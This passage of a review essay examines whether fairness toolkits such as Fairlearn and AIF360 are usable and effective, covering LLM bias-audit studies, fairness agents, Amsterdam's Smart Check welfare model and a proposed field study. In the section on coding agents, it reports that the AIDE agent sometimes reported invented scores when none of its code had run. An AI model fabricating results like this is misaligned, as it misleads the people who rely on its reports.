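The official must decide which replies count as the selected outcome before calculating the demographic parity difference. If only a recommendation counts, the difference is 0.10. If a suggestion to ask the teacher also counts, because teachers can arrange tutoring, the difference is zero. If the official ignores the refusals, 94 percent of the remaining replies in group B are helpful (75 of 80), compared with 79 percent in group A (75 of 95). The chatbot then seems to favour group B, although it refuses requests from group B four times as often as those from group A.

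Equalized odds would also require a record of which children need help. None of the four categories would reveal that the chatbot was more condescending to one group.

The choice of test prompts can also affect the result. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested a small open language model with prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They counted replies containing stereotyped keywords and treated 5 percent as the rate that a typical audit would flag. The rate was above 5 percent for all four groups when the model continued a story, but below 5 percent for all of them when it wrote a human resources memo. Two careful auditors could therefore have reached opposite verdicts on the model, although the study tested only one model and counting keywords is a crude way to detect stereotypes. Vladimirova and her co-authors want developers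 to publish their prompts and how they treated refusals with every result.

A language model used as a classifier can produce a column of decisions. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists hiring and financial risk assessment among the tasks for which organisations use language models this way. If a language model gave a yes or no on each student's record, the district could load the answers into `MetricFrame`, and the earlier usability findings would apply fairly directly.

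### Why published instruments went unused

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluated chatbots, search engines and other systems built on language models. Six worked at large technology companies, three at AI start-ups, two at other large companies and one at a non-profit. The hour-long interviews took place between June and August 2024. The team included Hanna Wallach, a co-author of Holstein's study, and Jean Garcia-Gathright, a co-author of Richardson's.

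Harvey and colleagues asked participants about published instruments for measuring representational harms, such as demeaning stereotypes. These instruments include datasets, metrics, programs that flag toxic text, and benchmarks, which combine a dataset with a way of scoring a model's answers. Participants knew of many instruments, but no more than two participants used any one of them. The researchers divide the reasons for this low use into two kinds. Some instruments were not useful, and others went unused even though they might have been.

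Instruments were unhelpful mainly because they lacked validity (they did not measure what they were supposed to) or did not fit the product. One participant examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many of its samples merely contained words about gender. Half of the participants distrusted public benchmarks altogether, because a model may have seen the answers in training. All 12 had rejected instruments that were not specific enough to their own systems. For example, a test based on casual conversation poorly suited an assistant used at work.

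The practical obstacles were more familiar. Some participants could not send customers' data to an outside tool, and others could not use a dataset because of its licence. Some had no time to search for an instrument, so they made their own. One company wanted a short list of test cases that the system had to pass before release, but it was unclear how to extract such a list from a large benchmark.

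A bias test can be easy to use without being valid. A practitioner could download the gender dataset, run it in ten minutes and understand how the score was calculated. A usability researcher would record a success, although the score would be a poor measure of gender bias. Clearer documentation might help practitioners notice this flaw sooner, but it would not make the score a better measure.

Validity also matters with tabular data, as in the example of the teachers' referrals, but the quantity Fairlearn calculates has a fixed definition. Because "stereotype" has none, one instrument may count only insulting stereotypes and another may include flattering ones. Their scores can then differ even if both work as intended.

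A valid score can still be hard to use. One participant said that "you end up with a number" and must then decide when it becomes a problem. Several participants gave low priority to harms they could not see how to fix. None reported rejecting an instrument because its results were inconsistent, although researchers have often documented this problem. Harvey and colleagues suggest that practitioners reject instruments for other reasons before they get to checking consistency.

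The interviewers worked from a prepared list of seven qualities, including validity and specificity, which may partly explain why every participant discussed those two. The researchers emailed 73 people they did not know and interviewed only one. They think the sample probably contains too many people who had trouble with the instruments, and they make no claim about how common the problems are.

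A later study suggests that some of these problems also arise outside bias measurement. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners about how they evaluated products built on language models. Twelve started with "vibe checks", trying the product informally and judging its answers by instinct. None ran a comprehensive set of benchmarks, which one participant called "bordering on useless". Some collected results but could not act on them because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model.

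Most of these practitioners used someone else's model over the internet. Such a team usually can't reweight the training data or retrain the model, so it couldn't use many of the mitigation algorithms in Fairlearn and AIF360. It could change its instructions to the model, filter the answers or switch to another model.

### User studies from 2026

Newer tools try to make bias in text easier to see. *LLM BiasScope* (2026) describes one that sends a user's prompt to several language models, flags biased sentences in the replies and names the type of bias. Users do not have to define an outcome, but they must trust the detector's definition of bias.

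Verheyden and colleagues also measured how well the human resources employees and job seekers in their study understood FairAware, which works with a table of invented candidates. Forty-two of the 70 participants found the worst-off group, but the median score on a test of how the tool worked rose only from 39.6 percent beforehand to 43.2 percent afterwards. The score did not predict who found the right group. People who already knew about fairness metrics felt they understood the tool better than the others did, but they scored little better.

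*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) collected 506 cases in which language models made different everyday decisions for people from different social groups, and asked 500 people which cases deserved attention. The size of the disparity only partly explained their choices, so ranking the cases by a metric would not have reproduced their priorities. However, participants sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes as realistic, which is a weakness of asking the public.

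None of these researchers watched practitioners use a bias tool on a language model from their own work. Like the early research on fairness toolkits, the evidence includes interviews about what practitioners need but little observation of them using the tools.

### Bita, an assistant that gives advice

Bita is a chat assistant for software testers who lack expertise in fairness. According to *Bita*, a session works as follows:

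1. The tester describes the system's purpose, inputs, outputs and users, and can upload a test plan.
2. Bita searches a collection of fairness research and tool documentation for passages related to the request.
3. It combines those passages with the request and the earlier conversation in a prompt.
4. ChatGPT or Gemini writes the answer, which Bita stores so that later answers can build on it.

The tester can ask Bita for a list of possible sources of bias, a review of the test plan or a "charter" (a short brief for an open-ended testing session). Bita does not calculate fairness metrics or run a toolkit, so a tester who follows its advice still has to find the data and carry out the tests.

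No practitioners took part in the evaluation. The developers tried Bita with a fixed set of prompts on two products, a sign language translator and a "smart lipstick" application. Bita flagged that the test plan for the translator included no older signers or variations in signing speed. For the lipstick, it suggested testing different skin tones and lighting conditions. These are sensible ideas, but the developers did not compare them with what testers would have thought of without Bita, or check what Bita missed. They acknowledge that professional testers still need to assess Bita.

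They also compared Bita with other fairness-testing tools, but their text and table disagree. According to the text, 39 of 42 tools detect bias and 14 evaluate tests. The table lists only 41 other tools, of which 22 detect bias and none evaluates tests. It even marks AIF360 as unable to detect bias. The claim that Bita is more usable than these tools is therefore based on its design rather than on observed use.

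### Agents that write and run the analysis

A coding agent is a language model that can write code, run it, read the error messages and try again, so it can do more than give advice. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a web application that uses a language model to carry out most of a fairness analysis. The user uploads a table, and the application suggests the sensitive attributes, a fairness metric and a mitigation method, any of which the user can override. The application then trains an ordinary model for comparison and searches for one that keeps the metric near a chosen limit.

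Dai and colleagues tested the application on census and law school records with five language models and a limit of 0.05. It generally came close to the limit. In one law school test, the application reached a demographic parity difference of 0.0497 with one model but was only 72.5 percent accurate. With the other four, it was about 90 percent accurate and the differences were similar. Dai and colleagues say that the application reduces development time and the need for expertise, but their experiments had no participants and measured neither.

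Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, examined how much an agent does without detailed instructions. They asked two agents, AIDE and MLZero, to build a model that detects skin cancer in photographs. Each agent received four versions of the request and worked on each version seven times. AIDE's results show how much the wording mattered:

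| Request | Models for which AIDE measured and tried to improve fairness |
|---|---|
| Classify the photographs | 0 of 7 |
| Also "be fair towards skin tone" | 0 of 7 |
| Also minimise a named fairness metric | 3 of 7 |
| Also consider some named mitigation methods | 7 of 7 |

Even the most detailed request did not make the models fairer. They often did little better than guessing for the darkest skin tones, and giving photographs of those skin tones more weight in training did not help. A model that experts had built from a cleaned version of the same dataset was much fairer. Richter and colleagues also had to repair AIDE, because it sometimes reported invented scores when none of its code had run successfully.

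The agents in this experiment used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which much stronger models have since replaced. Newer agents may respond better to a vague request or find a better remedy.

In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write machine-learning programs that predict outcomes such as creditworthiness from a list of attributes. The programs used a given sensitive attribute about 88 percent of the time, although they usually left out irrelevant ones such as favourite colour. Most of Deng and colleagues' participants had left sensitive attributes out. Bui and colleagues count using a sensitive attribute as bias because they regard fairness through unawareness as a basic principle, although removing the attribute leaves its proxies in place. They checked a sample of the programs by hand and found no steps to make the predictions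 fairer.

### Which barriers an agent could remove

The best evidence concerns installation, though it comes from other kinds of software. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that an agent system called SetupX correctly set up 92 percent of 100 Python projects, while Claude Code set up 73 percent. According to *SetupX* (2026), 19 of the 100 were highly difficult. In one difficult project, an agent failed repeatedly because of strict version requirements involving TensorFlow, which AIF360 needs for adversarial debiasing.

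Code from research papers is harder to get running. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models 51 such projects and checked whether an experiment from each paper would run. The best model succeeded with 26. In 102 of the 181 failures across all five, the agent stopped because it wrongly judged the task complete. Some of these projects required a custom operating system kernel, which no ordinary fairness toolkit needs, and the models predate the latest releases. A current agent would therefore probably get more than five of Nguyen and colleagues' 41 tools running, although it could not restore code behind a dead link. A practitioner should still run a small example with a known answer before trusting the installation.

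Agents should also help with syntax. AIDE wrote fairness code every time the request named both a metric and some methods, so a practitioner who knows what to calculate may no longer need to learn a toolkit's commands. Whether this improves the analysis is unknown. A practitioner can accept an agent's choice of metric without questioning it, just as Deng and colleagues' participants copied examples uncritically.

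The choice of groups is harder to automate. The system in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) writes the report, but the user has to name the outcome and the sensitive attribute. By default, the system in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) restricts every attribute that the task does not explicitly require. In *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025), people chose the dataset and the fairness metric before any agent began work. In the tutoring example, an agent could suggest comparing students by home language, but only if the table recorded it or somebody could supply it.

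An agent could also help the school choose a metric by asking which mistake would do more harm and explaining what follows from each answer, but the school would have to answer the question itself.

The remedy may also depend on facts outside the data. An agent that sees only the table cannot identify the struggling students whom teachers overlooked. A more capable agent might suggest reviewing the referrals, but school staff would still have to reassess the students, and someone with authority would have to decide whether to pay for more tutoring places.

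## What the studies can and cannot show about harm to people

The students in the tutoring example don't use Fairlearn themselves, so a better toolkit can help them only through what other people do with it. The data scientist has to run it and interpret the results correctly. The district has to change the model and start using the new version. Teachers then have to act on the model's recommendations, and the tutoring has to work.

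### From a usable toolkit to a better outcome

Researchers need different methods to observe these steps.

| Step | In the school district | How researchers can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| The team uses the toolkit | A data scientist runs Fairlearn on the tutoring model | Surveys, searches of public or company code |
| The team uses it correctly | The data scientist compares the right groups with a suitable metric | Think-aloud sessions, expert review of the code and the reasons for it |
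| The model changes | The district retrains the model or corrects its labels | Experiments that compare finished models, version histories |
| The changed model goes into use | Schools receive the new recommendations | Deployment records, interviews with managers |
| Decisions change | Different students get offers of tutoring | Records of each recommendation and what staff did with it |
| People are better off | Struggling students learn more | Follow-up of students by group, with a comparison group |

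Most of the research on toolkits concerns the first three rows. Cannavale and colleagues traced toolkit calls in public code, Deng and colleagues watched first-time users, Johnson and colleagues scored the models that students chose with fairkit-learn, and Balayn and colleagues compared newcomers' plans before and after a tutorial. None of these studies followed the people a model made predictions about.

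The later steps are harder to observe because they happen inside organisations, often over months. A company may not disclose which version of a model it deployed, and a school may not record why a teacher rejected a recommendation.

Observing a step also doesn't show that the toolkit caused it. If a district's model becomes fairer in the year after the district adopts Fairlearn, a new manager or cleaner records could be the reason. To attribute the improvement to Fairlearn, researchers would need to compare the district with similar districts that didn't use it.

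### Usability and effectiveness as separate questions

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined how researchers evaluate tools meant to make AI development more ethical, including fairness toolkits, documentation templates, workshop guides and licences. Madaio also co-authored the Fairlearn paper by Weerts and colleagues.

The team started with tools named in earlier reviews and used them to design a keyword search of the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research. By December 2022 it had a list of 243 tools. One author then removed 98, including 35 that were only mathematical methods and 17 that were general principles. From the remaining 145, the team chose 27 tools that varied in type, maker and stage of development, along with 37 publications about them. Ten of the 27 were software toolkits, among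 them Fairlearn, AIF360 and Aequitas. The publications include the studies by Lee and Singh, Richardson's team and Deng's team, so the review partly assesses research already covered here.

Most of the evaluations were small and qualitative. Nine publications described workshops, seven used worked examples and three used think-aloud interviews. Researchers usually studied one person working alone with a tool. Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly. They covered two workshop guides, a scenario game and a kit for community groups that want to challenge government use of AI. None covered a library that computes fairness metrics.

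Because the team selected publications for variety, four out of 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. The team also limited its search to English, and companies may have run evaluations they never published. But the sample includes the best-known fairness toolkits, and a published study of their effectiveness would have been an obvious choice.

Berman and colleagues distinguish usability, effectiveness and efficacy. Usability is how easily particular groups can use a tool. Effectiveness requires evidence that the tool caused a desired outcome in a given setting, while efficacy is whether it produces the outcome under ideal experimental conditions. By these definitions, the fairkit-learn experiment is mainly evidence of efficacy, because students chose fairer models when somebody had prepared the data and set the task, and the students' only competing demand was other homework.

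If a data scientist uses a familiar computer and familiar data, an hour in a laboratory may therefore show fairly well whether they can operate the toolkit at work. It shows much less about whether their employer's models will become fairer, because the session has no manager or deadline. In Richardson and colleagues' scenario, participants acted as their team's decision-maker and reviewed an analysis supposedly done by a colleague. The researchers compared participants' willingness to deploy a model before and after the fairness analysis, which comes close to the fourth step in the table. But a real decision-maker might have to persuade a client who has already paid for the model.

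Making a toolkit easier to use can also make it less effective. Designers usually want a tool to fit a busy practitioner's routine, but the tool is needed because that routine does not produce fair systems. A toolkit that made the data scientist ask teachers which mistake does more harm would be slower and more annoying to use, but might lead to a better model. An easy tool can also encourage too much trust. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis*, tools for governing AI can create a false sense of confidence unless somebody measures whether they work.

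Berman and colleagues recommend that evaluators begin with a theory of change, a chain of "if" statements that explains how using a tool should lead to its goal. Evaluators would ideally test every link, and would record other possible causes of a good result, such as pressure from management. Berman and colleagues also want researchers to study whole teams at several sites and to let affected communities help decide what counts as effective. They suggest shared standards and funding for the field. One of their models is the What Works Clearinghouse, through which the US Department of Education reviews the evidence for teaching methods.

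These proposals are sensible, but they don't resolve the hardest part, which is deciding what to measure and compare. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed measures of better development or better outcomes, and no settled idea of what a control group would be.

### How a metric can improve without helping the students

If the district makes the smaller correction from the worked example, the model selects 25 students in group B, 18 of them struggling, and the equalized odds difference falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Each of the last three rows below starts from this corrected model and adds one complication.

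| | Struggling students reached, group A | Struggling students reached, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35 of 50 (70%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 10 points |
| Corrected model | 35 of 50 (70%) | 18 of 25 (72%) | 2 points |
| Teachers reject six of the offers in B | 35 of 50 (70%) | 12 of 25 (48%) | 22 points |
| Another 20 struggling students in B are missing from the data | 35 of 50 (70%) | 18 of 45 (40%) | 30 points |
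| Ten students in B cannot stay because the last bus leaves first | 35 of 50 (70%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 38 points |

Fairlearn would return 0.02 in all of the last four rows, because it receives only the model's selections and the recorded labels. These inputs don't cover the teachers' decisions, the students who joined too late to have a record, or the bus timetable. If the tutoring is poor, even the students who attend may learn nothing from it.

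Overrides and missing data are common in real systems. Four data scientists at the City of Amsterdam describe a model that estimates whether a home is an illegal holiday rental. Employees see the main reasons for each estimate and can ignore the model's advice if the reasons don't seem to make sense. An employee who overrides a mistaken estimate may spare someone a pointless visit from an inspector. The city doesn't record every sensitive attribute that the team wanted to examine, so it can't compare some groups.

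A gap can also close because one group loses something. If the district left group B alone and selected only 30 struggling students in group A, the model would reach 60 percent of the struggling students in each group. The gap in true positive rates would be zero, but five students would lose their tutoring and nobody would gain any. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) demonstrates this effect, called levelling down, with standard examples from the how-to guides for Fairlearn and AIF360, so a beginner could cause it by following the instructions correctly. Some of AIF360's sample code did not even improve fairness on the data used to train the model.

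### What usability research can still contribute

Defenders of usability research can reply that a tool helps no one if nobody can use it. Suppose that 100 teams try a toolkit and 40 use it correctly. Of those 40, 20 change their models, ten deploy the changes, and people end up better off in five places. Better management or tutoring would not help the 60 teams that got a wrong answer and believed it, but clearer documentation could help some of them. If it raised the number of correct users to 80 and the later proportions stayed the same, people would benefit in ten places instead of five.

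Watching people misuse a toolkit can also reveal a danger before a model affects anyone. If a participant in a think-aloud session reverses the labels and reports a small gap, no student loses a place as a result, and the toolkit's developers can fix the problem without waiting for a trial to show that the mistake does harm.

Researchers studying outcomes would still need usability findings. If districts with a toolkit did no better than districts without one, researchers could not tell from the outcomes alone whether the toolkit had failed to help or people had been unable to use it.

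This is a good argument for doing usability research, but an easy session still isn't evidence of less harm. The five places in the example could become ten only because the later proportions stayed the same. If the extra users mostly applied mitigation algorithms that levelled down, easier software would lead to more harm.

### Amsterdam's welfare model in live use

A brief search found no field study that follows a named fairness toolkit into deployment. The nearest case is a welfare model called Smart Check, which the city of Amsterdam adjusted for fairness and then ran on real applications in 2023. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the results with the city's help.

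Smart Check gave each welfare application a risk score, and the city investigated those with high scores. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with serious errors. They chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because an investigation is a burden on someone who has done nothing wrong.

They first tested the model on past applications, and experts rechecked the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 percent of Dutch applicants. However, 39.6 percent of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3 percent for the others, so by this measure the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The city kept to its chosen measure, the share of applicants wrongly flagged, and reweighted the training data by nationality,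 much as AIF360's reweighing method would. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

In the live pilot, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, which is not a large number for comparing error rates between groups. If the model had wrongly flagged 120 of 800 men and 146 of 800 women, for example, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 8 percent of the time.

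The accounts disagree about whether the pilot worked in other respects. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether the pilot allowed a comparison with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with, while the Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing the same applications.

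The city stopped the project in November 2023 because it could not rule out that the model discriminated. It went back to screening by caseworkers. In the city's earlier tests, caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without a proper comparison, nobody can say whether applicants were better off with or without the model.

The published results also count wrong flags, which are not quite the same as harm. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the official description of Smart Check, one employee first checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second then investigated, and a third made the final decision. A wrongly flagged applicant might never have known, or might have had to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit. Anke van der Vliet, who sat on a council representing welfare recipients, recalled its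 members' first reaction to the plan: "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" A year before the pilot began, the council asked the city to stop the experiment.

Smart Check therefore shows the risk of relying on tests before deployment, but it does not test a toolkit, because the accounts do not name the software that the city used to reweight the data. Data scientists elsewhere in the city government did know AIF360 and Aequitas. They consulted the documentation for both when they worked on the holiday-rental model, and chose reweighing.

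### How a field study could work

Researchers could test a toolkit's effect on people by recruiting school districts that already plan to build a tutoring model. The study might run as follows:

1. Researchers, districts and students' families agree which outcomes matter, and the researchers publish the plan before the study starts.
2. Researchers pair similar districts. In each pair, they randomly choose one team to receive a fairness toolkit with training and support, while the other team follows its ordinary practice.
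3. Every team records which groups it compared, which metric it chose, what it changed and why. Researchers remove the names of any toolkits, and reviewers who do not know which teams received one judge the choices.
4. Districts put their models into use and record each recommendation, the teacher's decision and whether the student attended.
5. At the end of the year, all students sit the same test, including those who were missing from the model's data. Researchers compare the results by group.

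The comparison teams should be free to work as they normally would, even if that includes running Fairlearn, because the study is meant to measure what the new support adds. Researchers should report the results for each group as well as the gap between them, or they could mistake levelling down for success. A third set of teams could receive only a short text about bias, as half of Dong and colleagues' participants did, which would help separate the effect of the software from the effect of a reminder.

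*Better Together?* (2025) measured harm in this way in a child protection experiment, although the tool it tested was not a fairness toolkit. The experiment randomized whether an algorithmic tool was available for a child's case and later compared an index of harm to the children. Across four ways of dividing the children into groups, the tool reduced the disparity in harm by an estimated 55 to 82 percent, but none of these reductions was statistically significant, even with 4,681 observations. Effects on disparities are hard to measure because they depend on a difference between two groups, one of which may be small. In one comparison, the smaller group had only 170 children.

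The school study would need many teams, since it assigns teams to the toolkit and not individual students. A standard formula gives the number needed in each half of the study for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gap in test scores across districts, and δ is the average amount by which the toolkit reduces the gap. If both are six points on a 100-point test, the study needs 16 teams in each half. Now suppose a changed model reaches the students in only half the districts, and the toolkit reduces the gap by six points there and not at all elsewhere. The average reduction is then three points, and the study needs 63 teams in each half. Pairing similar districts would lower these numbers somewhat.

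Cost is an obvious obstacle. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) identifies the expense of setting up real-world randomised experiments as their main drawback. Amsterdam estimated it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte. At that price, building models for 32 teams would cost about €17 million, and for 126 teams about €67 million. Researchers could avoid most of this by recruiting districts that would build a model anyway, but they would still have to pay for training, reviewers and a year of data collection. They would also have to use one version of the toolkit throughout, so the results might apply to software its developers had since replaced.

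Privacy law makes the follow-up harder, because researchers need each student's group as well as their results. Amsterdam could not legally share applicants' records with the journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their code to the city, which ran it on the real data and returned only totals. Districts could do the same if they saved the data and code from the start. Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

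Some people will object to the random assignment. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) acknowledges that randomisation may be repugnant in some applications and suggests an alternative, regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. If the district offers tutoring to students who score above 0.60, those at 0.61 and 0.59 should be much alike apart from the offer. Their later results would show whether the tutoring helped students near the cut-off in each group, but not whether a toolkit had improved the model. A randomised study could reduce the risk by first running every model on past records, as Amsterdam did, and by deciding in advance how large a gap would require a district to stop.

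Some teams assigned a toolkit will ignore it, and some comparison teams will install one because it is free or because an AI coding assistant suggests it. Researchers should still analyse every team in its assigned group, including teams that abandon their models. A district that sees a large gap and hires more tutors instead of using its model may have made the best use of the toolkit, and its students should be included in the results.
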